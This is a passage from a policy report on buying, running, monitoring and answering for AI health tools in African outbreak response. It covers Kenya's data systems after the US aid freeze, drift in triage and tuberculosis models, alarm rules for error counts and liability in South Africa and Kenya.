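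A contract term requiring the supplier to deposit its source code can offer less protection than it appears to. The deposit is useless if it is two years old or if nobody else can turn it into a working program, so an outside engineer should rebuild the platform from it every year. For AI, the deposit has to include the model's weights, instructions and settings. Many suppliers cannot provide the weights because they rent a general-purpose model from another company, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. The ministry should require these suppliers to keep a second model ready that has passed the same tests.

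Paying for AI tools by use can give suppliers bad incentives. If the ministry pays for each alert, the supplier earns more from a model that raises too many. If it pays for each recommendation that nurses accept, the supplier has a reason to make the tool hard to overrule. A flat fee for each site that regularly uses the tool avoids both problems. The fee should also cover surges in use, because per-query charges could rise sharply during an outbreak.

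A large AI company may refuse to change its standard terms for a small country. The country can still send the company only text without names, or buy through a local firm that accepts the obligations those terms leave out. If the company insists on training its models on patients' records, the ministry should choose another supplier, even if the price is low.

### Free tools are purchases too

Lightwave went from 23 facilities to a contract for 950, and South Africa's supplier went from providing a laboratory tool to providing a national case management system. There are good reasons to expand the role of a company whose product already works, but the real competition may then take place at the pilot stage, when the sums are small and few people are paying attention. If the pilot is free, there may be no competition at all.

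A free tool also takes up staff time from the first day. If 100 nurses each spend ten minutes a day on it, that adds up to almost 17 hours, or about two nurses' working days. By the end of the free period, the nurses have learned its menus and built up records in it, so any rival has to offer enough to justify starting again.

Ministries should put a donated tool through the same steps as a purchase. To decide which procurement rules apply, they can value the tool at the cost of three years of national use, including staff time, instead of at zero. The agreement needs an end date, a price for continuing and the same rights to data and access as a paid contract. Before the pilot grows, the ministry should give other suppliers the same test cases and technical documents, and a chance to bid. If a donor pays the company, the ministry should also sign the contract. Otherwise the donor may hold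 the administrator account and the right to end the service.

This could deter some generous offers during an outbreak. A standard two-page agreement for free trials, limited to 90 days and a few sites, would let a ministry accept most of them within a day. A company that refuses to let the ministry export its own data under such an agreement probably expects to make money by controlling that data.

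### Contracts agreed before an outbreak

A ministry can do most of the procurement work before an outbreak through a framework agreement, which fixes suppliers, prices and terms but buys little or nothing until the ministry places an order. It can also buy a platform before an outbreak. In June 2026, for example, Kenya's State Department for Medical Services invited open bids for a national laboratory information system under the country's health emergency preparedness programme (*Request for Bid*, 2026).

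South Africa's vaccination programme offers some evidence that shared contracts help. Provinces ordered through government-wide contracts, and auditors had no procurement findings against them. The national health department ran its own bidding, where the auditors found subjective scoring and a failure to spot possible collusion between bidders. They blamed a unit with a limited grasp of procurement rules. The comparison is not quite fair, because a province that orders from an existing contract has fewer chances to make a mistake. It also covers vaccines and related services, with no separate result for software. Shared contracts also carry a risk, because a bad tender affects everyone who uses the contract.

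The record for protective equipment is more mixed. KwaZulu-Natal and North West told auditors that they were using existing contracts where possible to get market prices, but the auditors still found overpriced goods in both provinces in their second report. The provinces may have bought some of those goods before they started using those contracts.

Direct awards are quick, cost nothing in years without an outbreak, and let the ministry choose the best tool available that week. Being able to choose late matters more for AI than for most products, since a model named in a contract signed two years ago would now be badly out of date. A framework for AI should therefore fix the terms and the test instead of the model. Suppliers could submit their latest versions twice a year, and the ministry would drop any that failed the test.

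Keeping suppliers ready may require a yearly fee. Suppose the fee is $20,000 and the ministry has a one-in-four chance of needing the service in any year. The fee is then worth paying if an emergency purchase would cost at least $80,000 more, counting the higher price, the delay and the mistakes. Such a fee is easy to justify for hosting, text messages, translation and laboratory connections, which almost every outbreak requires, but usually not for a tool aimed at one rare disease.

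The best arrangement for most ministries is a framework with two or three suppliers for these common services, and direct awards for unforeseen needs. When a ministry makes a direct award, it should also open a competition and complete it before the 90 days are up. It might renew the award once if the outbreak makes a competition impossible. By a second renewal, staff will know only one system and most of the data will be in it, so the procurement authority should approve that renewal only after the ministry has shown that it can export the data and use them in another system.

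## Keeping a platform running when funding, hosting or suppliers fail

A contract with a supplier does not bind a foreign government that funds the supplier or a criminal who breaks into the servers. Ministries tend to discover such dependencies when one of them fails, and Kenya discovered several at once in early 2025.

### Kenya after the aid freeze

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign aid, which paid for much of Kenya's health data work. UNAIDS's *Impacts of U.S. pause of foreign assistance on global AIDS programmes* (2025) records that US-funded organisations had to stop work and put staff on leave. The US had been supporting about 41,500 health workers, 18% of Kenya's total, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *The System is Folding in on Itself* (2025).

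On 10 March 2025, Kenya's health ministry warned President William Ruto of a "domino effect" across the health system from US health cuts (Jerving, 2025, *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of 'domino effect' of US health cuts*). The ministry's report named seven platforms that lacked maintenance and equipment (Muchangi, 2025, *Duale wants health data moved to local servers*). They included the Kenya Health Information System (KHIS), which used DHIS2 to hold national aggregate data; KenyaEMR, which held HIV patients' records; and platforms for immunisation, blood donations and medical supplies.

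The missing maintenance money was a small sum, up to KSh140 million (about $1.1 million), according to a newspaper figure repeated in Kenyans.co.ke's *Data Protection Office Begins Probe* (2025). Nation's *How US funding freeze derails Kenya's tracking of disease outbreaks* reports a government assessment that security updates would be missed and reporting errors would increase. Where outside vendors managed a system, the government would have to pay high licence fees or switch systems and risk losing data.

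In March, health officials complained that they had lost backend access, meaning direct access to the stored records behind the on-screen forms and charts. Muchangi reports that officials in HIV programmes still lacked full access in June. Without backend access, an official may be able to look up a county's total for last month but can't ask a new question, such as how many patients with fever came from one town. An AI model that reads the stored records would have no input.

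Other claims are less certain. The boldest is The Standard's headline, *Patients on their own as US takes custody of critical heathcare data*, but the article opens with a much weaker claim, a government report that some data "may not be available". The Data Commissioner opened an investigation the next day. On 4 April the ministry said that data on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections were safe on its own servers, but Muchangi reports that USAID-funded partners operated the servers for most platforms.

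TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* places the servers in the United States, which is doubtful for at least some of them. USAID's *Health IT fact sheet* (2022) describes a University of Nairobi project that maintained KHIS and provided a data centre to help back up the ministry's systems. TechCabal and Muchangi also cite a UNAIDS report from May for the claim that Kenya could not get data from KHIS. But UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025), dated 4 April, only relayed "media reports" of the problem. Unless UNAIDS later found its own evidence, the claim came from earlier press coverage.

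None of these accounts shows that anyone seized or moved the records. It seems more likely that the people who held the passwords and understood the databases had stopped work without a handover.

### Kenya's systems in 2026

The health minister, Aden Duale, called for locally managed systems at the World Health Assembly in May 2025 but gave no clear timetable. In September, the national public health institute received its own server, according to Uasin Gishu News' *Kenya National Public Health Institute Receives Data Modernisation Initiative Infrastructure Server* (2025). By December, a senior official said, the government had taken over the hosting and management of KenyaEMR and the platforms for immunisation, blood, tuberculosis and malaria, as Njaaga (2025) reported in *Oluga*. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement in April that HIV records were already on its own servers.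 Those records would not have needed a new host, so perhaps only their management changed.

KenyaEMR now serves more than 2,300 health facilities and runs on Amazon hardware that the consulting firm Palladium installed in Kenya, according to *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities* (Njaaga, 2026). The login page of the Kenyan Ministry of Health's *KHIS Aggregate* has a web address belonging to the government's Digital Health Agency, but the address does not show where the server is.

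The agency was poorly prepared to take over. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Digital Health Agency* (2026) found that in the year to June 2025 the agency had no disaster recovery plan, no backup strategy and no risk assessment. All its staff were on loan from government. It spent half of its KSh100 million in funding on travel, subsistence and other allowances. This was its first year of operations, and a national rollout does involve travel, but it could have written a backup plan at very little cost.

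Money is still the largest dependency. External funding for health in Kenya fell from KSh126 billion to KSh54 billion in 2025/26 (Kenya News Agency, 2026). The US had planned to spend $175 million on the country's health data systems over five years, including maintenance of KenyaEMR (The Standard, *Exit USAID enter G2G*). That is $35 million a year, about 45 times the agency's government funding. On 8 December 2026, Kenya's High Court nullified the agreement behind the plan (Jamaica Gleaner, *Court nullifies US$2.5b 'America First' health deal*, 2026). The government will appeal (allAfrica, *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional*, 2026). Kenya has moved much of its data back into the country but has not yet secured the money to maintain it.

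### A bankrupt parent, a ransomware attack and a rented model

Rwanda lost a popular service because of a bankruptcy abroad. Babyl, a subsidiary of the British company Babylon, let people with basic phones dial a short code and get a call back from a nurse or doctor. More than two million people registered, and in 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with the company. Babylon collapsed in August 2023. A buyer took over its British business, but the Rwandan service closed.

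The danger to Babyl in Rwanda was in the accounts of its parent, Babylon, and checking Babyl's own performance would not have revealed it. Babylon's heavy losses were public because its shares were listed in New York. After the bankruptcy, the nurses could still have answered calls if someone had been able to pay them and keep the system on. A ministry that relies on a subsidiary should therefore read the parent's accounts every year, own the short code, and have the right to take over the software and the staff's contracts.

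On 22 June 2024, criminals attacked South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which serves about 80% of the population. They used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, and deleted parts of the system, including backups. Laboratories kept testing samples but could not send results to hospitals automatically, so staff phoned through the urgent ones. Recovery took weeks, and the country had an mpox outbreak at the time.

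At least one backup should be kept offline, with a password used for nothing else, so that an intruder who gets into the main system cannot delete it too. The ministry should also keep a printed list of the phone numbers that laboratories need for urgent results. A platform that uses AI also needs a way to tell missing results from negative ones. Otherwise, if laboratories stop reporting, a forecasting model could wrongly indicate that the epidemic has ended.

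A health platform that relies on a foreign AI model can lose access to it or have to pay more for it, even when the company behind the model is thriving. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would switch off its Codex programming models, though it later kept them available for researchers. In July 2024 it began blocking connections from countries it did not support. Google doubled the price of text sent to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model in June 2025. Companies usually give more than three days' notice, and prices for a given level of ability have mostly fallen, but a ministry can't count on either during an outbreak.

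Using a dated version of a model protects the ministry from unannounced updates, but providers retire dated versions too. The ministry should therefore have a backup model from a different company already running silently on a small share of cases, since testing one from scratch takes weeks. If the main model costs $72,000 a year, running a similarly priced backup on 5% of cases would add $3,600. The ministry should rent the two models through separate cloud accounts, since a billing dispute over a shared account could cut off both.

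### Finding the dependencies

A ministry can find most of its dependencies by taking one routine task and listing everything it relies on. A triage score sent to a nurse, for example, depends on her tablet, its battery, a mobile network, a server, a model, and someone to pay for each. It also depends on less visible parts, such as the web address, the security certificate that expires every year, and the text-message account. For each part, officials should record who pays and until when, who can switch it off, how long staff can work without it, and when someone last tried the replacement.

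They should then look for parts that would fail together. In Kenya, USAID was funding both the maintenance of KHIS and a data centre that helped to back up the ministry's systems. A single US government decision could end the funding for both, even though they would look like separate protections on a technical diagram.

A drill is more reliable than the written list. On a quiet day, the ministry's own engineers can try to restore last night's backup on an empty machine, without calling the supplier or any donor-funded staff. That way, they can find problems such as a missing password before an emergency.

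### Four parts that must all work

An AI tool that runs on a remote server needs power at the clinic, a network connection, a working host and a working model service. If each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, a nurse can use the tool about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The tool is then down for about 68 days a year, compared with about 18 for each part alone.

Failures are rarely independent, since a power cut can also take down the local phone mast. The tool would be available 95% of the time if all four parts always failed together, and 80% if no two ever did, so 81% is close to the worst case for parts this reliable.

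The table compares ways to improve on it. The local fallback is a simple checklist or a small model stored on the tablet, and it also works 95% of the time.

| Arrangement | Some advice available | Days a year without any |
|---|---|---|
| Distant model only | 81% | 68 |
| Distant model and a second model provider | 86% | 53 |
| Distant model and a local fallback that needs mains power | 94% | 21 |
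| Distant model and a local fallback with its own battery | 99% | 3 |

A second AI provider helps only when the first one fails. The local fallback also works when the network or host fails, and during power cuts if it has its own battery. A rural clinic may therefore benefit more from a charged battery pack than from a contract with another AI company.

The fallback will usually be less accurate than the main model. Suppose the remotely hosted model flags 90% of infected patients, a battery-powered checklist flags 75%, and about 19% of infected patients arrive during outages. The model alone would flag about 73 of every 100 infected patients. Using the checklist during outages would raise that to about 87. The screen has to show which of the two produced the advice so that nurses know when to be more cautious.

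The percentages also don't show how long each outage lasts. A platform that is down 5% of the time could be unavailable for 72 minutes every day, which staff can manage by entering records offline, or for 18 days in a row once a year, which could cover most of an Ebola contact's follow-up. A ministry should set a maximum length for a single outage as well as a yearly percentage. No percentage describes a permanent shutdown like Babyl's.

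### A five-year running budget

The budget below is for a hypothetical outbreak platform at 200 health facilities. The model's cost of 4 cents per patient comes from the Nairobi trial. The other prices are assumptions that a ministry would replace with its own.

| Line | Assumption | Cost per year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data clerks | One per facility at $250 a month | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
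| Devices | 400 tablets with battery packs at $250, all replaced in year four and a tenth in years two, three and five | $10,000 to $100,000 | $230,000 |
| Connectivity | $10 a month per tablet | $48,000 | $240,000 |
| Hosting | Main server and a backup at another site | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Engineers | Four at $20,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Model use | 30 patients a day per facility, 300 days a year | $72,000 | $360,000 |
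| Security | One specialist, updates and a yearly outside test | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Retraining | Courses for new staff, and retesting or retraining the model | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.01 million to $1.10 million** | **$5.23 million** |

Clerks account for 57% of the total cost and the model for only 7%. Donors like to pay for software and tablets, but the wages of the clerks who record the data are the easiest item to leave out of a budget, as happened when clerks went unpaid during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. If speech recognition let the ministry halve the clerks' hours, it would save $300,000 a year, about four times what the model costs. The ministry should not budget for that saving until a trial has shown that the records are just as complete.

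Fees for the AI model are a small part of the budget but could grow quickly. If the provider quadrupled its price, the five-year total would rise by about a fifth. An outbreak that tripled the number of patients for six months would add $72,000 in model fees. The ministry should therefore set a spending alert rather than an automatic cut-off, which could switch the tool off at the height of the epidemic.

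Each budget line should also show who pays and when that money ends. If a donor is paying, the ministry of finance should agree in writing which part of the national budget will take over. A reserve can cover a sudden gap. In this example, keeping the platform running for six months would cost $114,000 for hosting, connectivity, engineers and security, or $414,000 with the clerks' pay included. A ministry that can afford only the smaller sum will need the paper forms and a plan for entering the data from them later.

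A country as large as Kenya would need far more. Without the clerks, the imaginary platform costs about $2,200 per facility each year. All of the Digital Health Agency's government funding for 2024/25 comes to about $340 per facility using KenyaEMR. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because other bodies pay for some of the work and large systems cost less per site.

### Local servers or a foreign cloud

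Kenyan law largely treats hosting as a question of where data is kept. According to Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, regulations require data from primary and secondary health care to be stored or processed in Kenya unless there is a reciprocal data protection agreement. The Digital Health Act allows transfers abroad only in limited cases, such as health tourism.

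But Munga and Mosero argue that sovereignty depends on who decides how data are accessed, used and kept, as well as on where they are stored. *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) likewise warns that ownership without effective control risks becoming symbolic. It concerns data sharing with the US government, but the point also applies to a server in Nairobi if only a foreign contractor has the password.

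| | Ministry's own servers | Cloud in another country | Foreign company's hardware inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Strong, if ministry staff can run them | Weak, since the company or its government can cut off access | Mixed, since the machine is local but the supplier manages its software |
| Cost | High at the start, and idle capacity between outbreaks | Low at the start and easy to expand, but often billed in dollars | High, with a long commitment |
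| Security | Depends on a few local staff and their backups | Strong specialist teams, but a careless user can still expose everything | The supplier protects the equipment, and the ministry must still manage its users |
| Loss of the international link | Keeps working | Stops | Needs a test |

Amazon's hardware in Kenya belongs in the last column. An Amazon manager told Njaaga that it connects to the nearest Amazon region for management and operations, while Palladium says clinicians can still open and update records during network disruptions. Both statements may be true for a short disruption, but the ministry should test this by disconnecting the international link for several days to see what stops working. Data on local hardware also remains subject to foreign law, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they store it.

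South Africa's laboratory attack is a good reason not to assume that a public body's own servers are safer. A small ministry may have only one person who understands its servers, and no cover when that person is away. A commercial data centre inside the country is often a better choice, and more are opening. Njaaga describes one such Kenyan service in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*.

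For most ministries, the best arrangement is to host the platform in a professional data centre in the country and keep a second copy in another town under a different administrator. Where the law permits, they should also keep an encrypted copy abroad, which would survive a war or flood at home. The ministry should hold the encryption keys so that the host can't read the records, though it could still delete them. A country with no reliable data centre is better off using a foreign cloud and saving a weekly copy locally than relying on a makeshift server at the ministry.

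A large AI model needs expensive processors that would sit idle between outbreaks, so renting one abroad makes sense for work that doesn't involve patients' records. For triage, a smaller open-weight model on the ministry's own server also has the advantage of keeping patients' notes in the country.

### Making the platform routine, or closing it

After an outbreak ends, most emergency systems stay online with patients' records in them, but the project staff have left and nobody installs updates. To prevent this, the ministry should name an official to decide each platform's future within 90 days of the end of the outbreak. If there is no decision by then, the platform should stop accepting new records.

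The best sign that a platform should continue is that people use it routinely. According to Cavano (2025), writing for KenyaEMR's supplier, Palladium, the system began in HIV clinics and now covers whole health facilities. Its modular design helped it expand because developers could add other services without rebuilding the whole system. Nurses who use a platform every day for pregnancy and malaria care will still know how to use it during an Ebola outbreak, and daily use will reveal faults sooner.

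Moving a platform from emergency to routine use means replacing every temporary arrangement. The clerks need permanent posts like those Guinea created, and the running costs need a line in the national budget. The ministry has to take over the accounts for hosting, text messages and the web address from whoever opened them during the emergency. It also needs a legal basis for keeping the data, since the emergency one will have expired. Government staff should run the platform alone for a month while the project team is still there to help.

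In June 2026 a US-supported health programme gave tablets and other equipment to two Kenyan counties, according to Ciheb-Kenya's *Strengthening the System* (2026). Such tablets may last three or four years, so a county should budget for replacements as soon as it accepts them.

An AI model shouldn't automatically stay in use with the rest of the platform after the emergency. Its emergency authorisation ends, and the conditions it was tested in no longer apply. Without an outbreak, nearly all of an Ebola triage model's flags would be false alarms. The ministry can switch the model off and keep the tested version, its settings and the test cases for the next outbreak, provided the law allows it to keep a model trained on emergency data. The case for continuing to use a model that writes up patients' notes is stronger, but it would still need ordinary approval.

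If the ministry decides to close the platform, it should first move any records that patients still need into the national system and have a clinician check a sample of them. It should announce the closing date by radio and text message, and redirect the short code to a working service, because someone with a fever may dial it two years later without knowing that the project has ended. Then the engineers can cancel the accounts and delete the remaining copies of the records, including any that suppliers hold.

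## Monitoring AI tools in use and answering for harm

Nurses notice a failed server within minutes, but a model that has become less accurate is harder to spot because its answers look the same as before. Someone therefore has to count the model's errors, and someone needs the authority to switch it off. Few suppliers plan for this, even in rich countries. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

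### What to count each week

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Visits in which staff opened the tool's advice, out of all visits where they could have | High use may only mean that the screen forces staff to click |
| Missing data | Cases without an essential input, such as temperature | Staff may type a normal value to get past the screen |
| Agreement with laboratory results | Infected people whom the tool cleared, and uninfected people whom it flagged | Laboratories mostly test people whom the tool flagged |
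| Overrides | Advice that staff rejected, with their reason | Staff may be wrong to reject it |
| Time to action | Hours from a flag to an examination or isolation | A shortage of beds or vehicles looks like a slow tool |
| Results by group | All of the above by sex, language, region and type of facility | Small groups need several weeks of data |

An AI tool's agreement with laboratory results matters most and is the hardest to measure. In a Ugandan tuberculosis study, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, software scored chest X-rays from 0 to 1, and researchers asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.1. They therefore could not count the people with tuberculosis whose scores were too low for testing. To find such missed cases after launch, a ministry should keep sending a small random sample of the people the software clears for laboratory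 tests.

Advice on treatment needs a different check, because no single laboratory test can show whether a care plan was right. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Physicians examined the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the workers' plans from before and after AI feedback without knowing which was which. Few ministries could pay for this at every clinic, but two or three could do it for a week every few months.

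The number of times clinicians override an AI tool's advice is easy to count but also easy to misinterpret. In the Nairobi trial of Penda Health's tool, experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts. Agweyu and colleagues report that the experts rated 42 of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, while clinicians declined to follow 232. Most of the rejected advice was therefore acceptable. A rising override rate may mean that the model has got worse or that staff are tired of it, and the only way to tell which is to read a few dozen cases.

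Alert counts are just as ambiguous. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during their study, and they suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. A dashboard would show the same decline if the model had stopped detecting those mistakes.

### How an outbreak causes drift

A model drifts when its accuracy changes after deployment because patients, disease, equipment or practice have changed. An outbreak can change all four within weeks.

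*Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* (Fuller, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) used records of 282,051 emergency patients with suspected COVID-19 in South Africa's Western Cape to train and test a model that predicted who would die or need intensive care within 30 days. The model had a C index of 0.91 on other patients from the waves it was trained on, but 0.84 on patients from the Omicron wave. It also predicted about 1.7 times as many bad outcomes as occurred in that wave, because the rate of these outcomes had fallen from 4.0% to 2.0%. A hospital relying on the model would have kept beds for people who could have gone home.

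No hospital relied on the model, since the researchers ran these tests on past records. They also trained a version on all the waves together, which again scored 0.91. But that version was trained on data from Omicron patients, and a hospital has no data on patients with a new variant when it first appears.

Forecasts can drift in the same way. In a Spanish study, *Forecasting COVID-19 spreading through an ensemble of classical and machine learning models*, the machine learning models did best during Omicron when they used case counts alone. Data on vaccination and people's movements had helped with earlier variants, but Omicron spread more easily and evaded vaccines better, so those data no longer related to case numbers in the same way.

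A software update can change which cut-off a clinic should use. CAD4TB scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100, and clinics send people who score above a chosen cut-off for a sputum test. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions on X-rays from South Africa and Lesotho. Version 7 was more accurate than version 6, but to find 90% of people with tuberculosis, a clinic needed a cut-off of 52 with version 6 and 21 with version 7. A clinic that installed version 7 and kept the cut-off of 52 would have missed more than 10% of people with tuberculosis.

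With version 7, the cut-off needed to find 90% of cases also varied by X-ray machine, from 7 to 39 across five machines. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since the figure of 39 comes from only 17 people with tuberculosis, but it is still a good reason to recheck the cut-off whenever a clinic replaces its X-ray machine.

If a laboratory short of test kits starts testing only very sick patients, an AI tool may seem to improve because those patients are easier to recognise. A poor test can also hide a tool's failure completely. In Bunia, a tool that cleared all 20 patients would have agreed perfectly with a test that could not detect the virus.

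Monitoring staff should keep a dated list of changes in tests, case definitions, equipment and software. They can also watch the model's inputs, such as patients' average age or the share with no oxygen reading. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, point out that input checks work even when outcomes are slow to arrive. A change in inputs gives staff something specific to investigate, though it does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

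### An alarm rule and what it misses

Suppose testing before launch showed that 5% of the tool's decisions were wrong, and reviewers now check 200 randomly chosen decisions each week. They should expect ten errors on average (200 × 0.05), with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. A count of 20 or more should trigger a review, because it is more than three standard deviations above the average. If the tool has not changed, chance alone will produce such a count about once in seven years.

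| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 10 | 0.3% | 7 years |
| 7.5% | 15 | 12% | 9 weeks |
| 10% | 20 | 53% | 2 weeks |
| 15% | 30 | 99% | 1 week |

The rule detects a collapse in performance immediately but a moderate decline only slowly. A tool that makes 50% more errors than it should will usually run for about two months before anyone reviews it.

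A running total can detect a rise in errors sooner than a weekly limit. Feng and colleagues recommend the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which hospitals can adapt from industrial quality control. For this tool, reviewers could start at zero, add each week's errors and subtract 12, never letting the total go below zero. They would start a review when the total reached 12. At 15 errors a week, the total rises by about 3 each week, so the alarm comes after four or five weeks on average, instead of nine with the weekly limit. False alarms are about as rare under either rule. A ministry can use both rules on the same 200 decisions and still expect no more than about one false alarm every four years.

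But it should not reset the expected error rate to last year's average, because a tool that got slightly worse every year might then never trigger either alarm.

Neither rule works well for finding a failure that affects few people. Suppose a tenth of patients speak a language that the model has begun to misread, and the error rate among them rises from 5% to 30%. The expected total rises only to 15. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide this sort of decline. Reviewers could check an extra 50 decisions from one group each week, taking the groups in turn. When they reached the affected group, they would find about 15 errors among the 50, compared with two or three at the earlier error rate.

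The rules can also miss the most dangerous errors. If 1% of patients are infected, 200 decisions will cover about two infected patients, and a tool that wrongly cleared both would add only two errors to the count. Staff should therefore check what the tool advised for every laboratory-confirmed case.

Monitoring a language model requires one more precaution, because two doctors may disagree about whether its advice was wrong. A second reviewer can grade 20 of the 200 decisions without seeing the first reviewer's marks. If the two often disagree, the weekly count is a poor measure of the tool's performance.

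### Reporting an incident

Weekly counts are too slow to help a patient with Ebola whom the tool has just sent home. South Africa already has a reporting system for medical devices that could cover such cases. Regulation 17 of the *Regulations relating to Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices (IVDs)*, reproduced by acts.co.za, requires companies to report suspected harm to the regulator. Users who learn of such harm must report it to the company or the regulator.

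SAHPRA's reporting guide, *Medical Devices Adverse Events & FSCA FAQs*, gives companies 48 hours to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or serious deterioration, and 30 days to report an event that could cause either if it happened again. A tool that clears a person with Ebola should fall under the 48-hour deadline as a threat to public health. At the pace of the DRC's outbreak in May 2026, cases could double by the time a company reported on the tenth day.

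Under the guide, members of the public should report a batch number and an expiry date, send photographs, and keep the device. These steps suit a faulty test kit, but for an AI tool, investigators need the patient's record number, the time, the advice the tool gave and what the nurse did next. If the platform logs the model's version and inputs, the nurse can report the rest in a minute.

Even a good reporting system misses harm that nobody connects with the tool. Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but a patient whom the tool wrongly reassured may not come back. The later trial, in which researchers phoned patients after their visits, gives better evidence. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. Most clinics don't have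 the staff to make such calls.

### Stopping a tool and restarting it

A nurse should be free to ignore the tool for any patient, and the head of a clinic should be able to turn it off there. Only a named officer at the ministry should be able to suspend it nationally, but that officer needs a deputy and a phone line that is staffed at night. Feng and colleagues propose special hospital units to monitor AI and suspend it if necessary. Most African countries have too few specialists for a unit in every hospital, so one national team is more realistic.

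The supplier should not be able to veto a decision to turn the tool off after an alarm. It may be right that the alarm is false, but it also loses money while the tool is off.

A high weekly count should lead to a review within two days, not an automatic shutdown, because switching off a good tool also harms patients. Three events justify immediate suspension: a serious injury that the tool may have caused, an unapproved change to the model, or loss of the logs. The officer can limit the suspension to one language, scanner or district if the fault is clearly confined to it. During a suspension, staff return to the checklist they used before the tool was introduced.

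Before restarting the tool, the team should find the cause of the failure and run the corrected version on both the ministry's private test cases and the cases that went wrong. The team should then run it on live patients without using its results in their care. Someone who did not make the correction should approve the restart, which should begin in a few clinics.

If a tool has been clearing infected people for three weeks, turning it off does not help those already sent home. Staff also need to find them in the logs and call or visit them, starting with those cleared most recently.

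### Which countries have these rules

South Africa has the most detailed published requirements among the countries discussed here. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks manufacturers to compare samples of a tool's output with the correct results and to record when clinicians reject its suggestions. It also asks them to tell the regulator about any change that may affect safety. SAHPRA can audit a tool, demand corrections, and in severe cases suspend or revoke its authorisation.

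SAHPRA has not begun to register individual medical devices. For now it licenses the companies that make or import them, and each company lists its devices in its application. A nurse therefore can't look up a registration to see whether the regulator has examined a particular model. SAHPRA's guideline *Post Market Surveillance and Post-Market Clinical Follow-Up Studies* (2025) offers recommendations but allows companies to use other methods.

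Botswana has a reporting system, at least on paper. The Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority's *National Guidelines for Medical Device Adverse Events Reporting* set deadlines and provide a reporting tool. The guidelines cover medical devices in general, so they may not apply to a chatbot or an outbreak forecast.

Kenya's 2025 regulations require yearly audits of certified digital health products, but the country has no dedicated AI law in force, according to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). A bill that had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026 would class health care AI as high-risk and, Chambers notes, require companies to keep performance records for at least five years. The bill would also create a commissioner who could inspect AI systems, examine their training data and investigate complaints, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new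 digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). The law firm Bowmans questions whether such broad powers are proportionate.

The courts may act faster than the Senate. iAfrica reports that Kenya's High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights to privacy and equality.

Kenya's bill would also create a public register of high-risk AI systems. A health ministry could start its own without a new law, using one web page that lists each tool's name, version, purpose, test results and past suspensions, the clinics using it, and a phone number for complaints. Each clinic could put up a printed copy of the entries for the tools it uses. The register would also help independent auditors, who need to know which tools exist before choosing which to examine. Auditors should select cases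 from the logs themselves, because suppliers probably won't offer their worst examples.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a tool rates a man with early Ebola as low-risk. A nurse sends him home, where he infects his wife and then dies. His family could blame the nurse, the clinic, the ministry or the developer, and different legal rules apply to each.

| | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Liable for negligence if a reasonable clinician would have caught the error | The same test of negligence |
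| Clinic or hospital | Answers for its employees' negligence | Answers for its employees' negligence |
| Government | Answers for public hospitals, usually through the province, but claimants must normally give notice within six months | Answers for its employees, but claimants have only 12 months to sue for negligence |
| Developer | May be liable without negligence under the Consumer Protection Act, whose definition of goods includes software | The family would most likely have to prove negligence or a breach of consumer law |

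South Africa's Consumer Protection Act looks like the family's best basis for a claim against the developer, but a court might find that a patient who never bought or used the tool was not a consumer under the Act. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right not to face significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A developer would reply that the nurse made this decision, even if she had 90 seconds and no reason to doubt the score. Kenya's AI bill may not settle the matter, since analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* see gaps in how it handles liability.

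In both countries, the family has to show that correct advice would probably have saved the man or his wife, which is hard to prove because the ministry or supplier holds the logs. Current law therefore puts most of the pressure on the nurse and her employer, whom the family can easily identify, and little on the company that may have caused the error. A ministry can correct some of this by giving families the relevant log entries on request. It can also promise not to discipline staff who followed approved advice in good faith.

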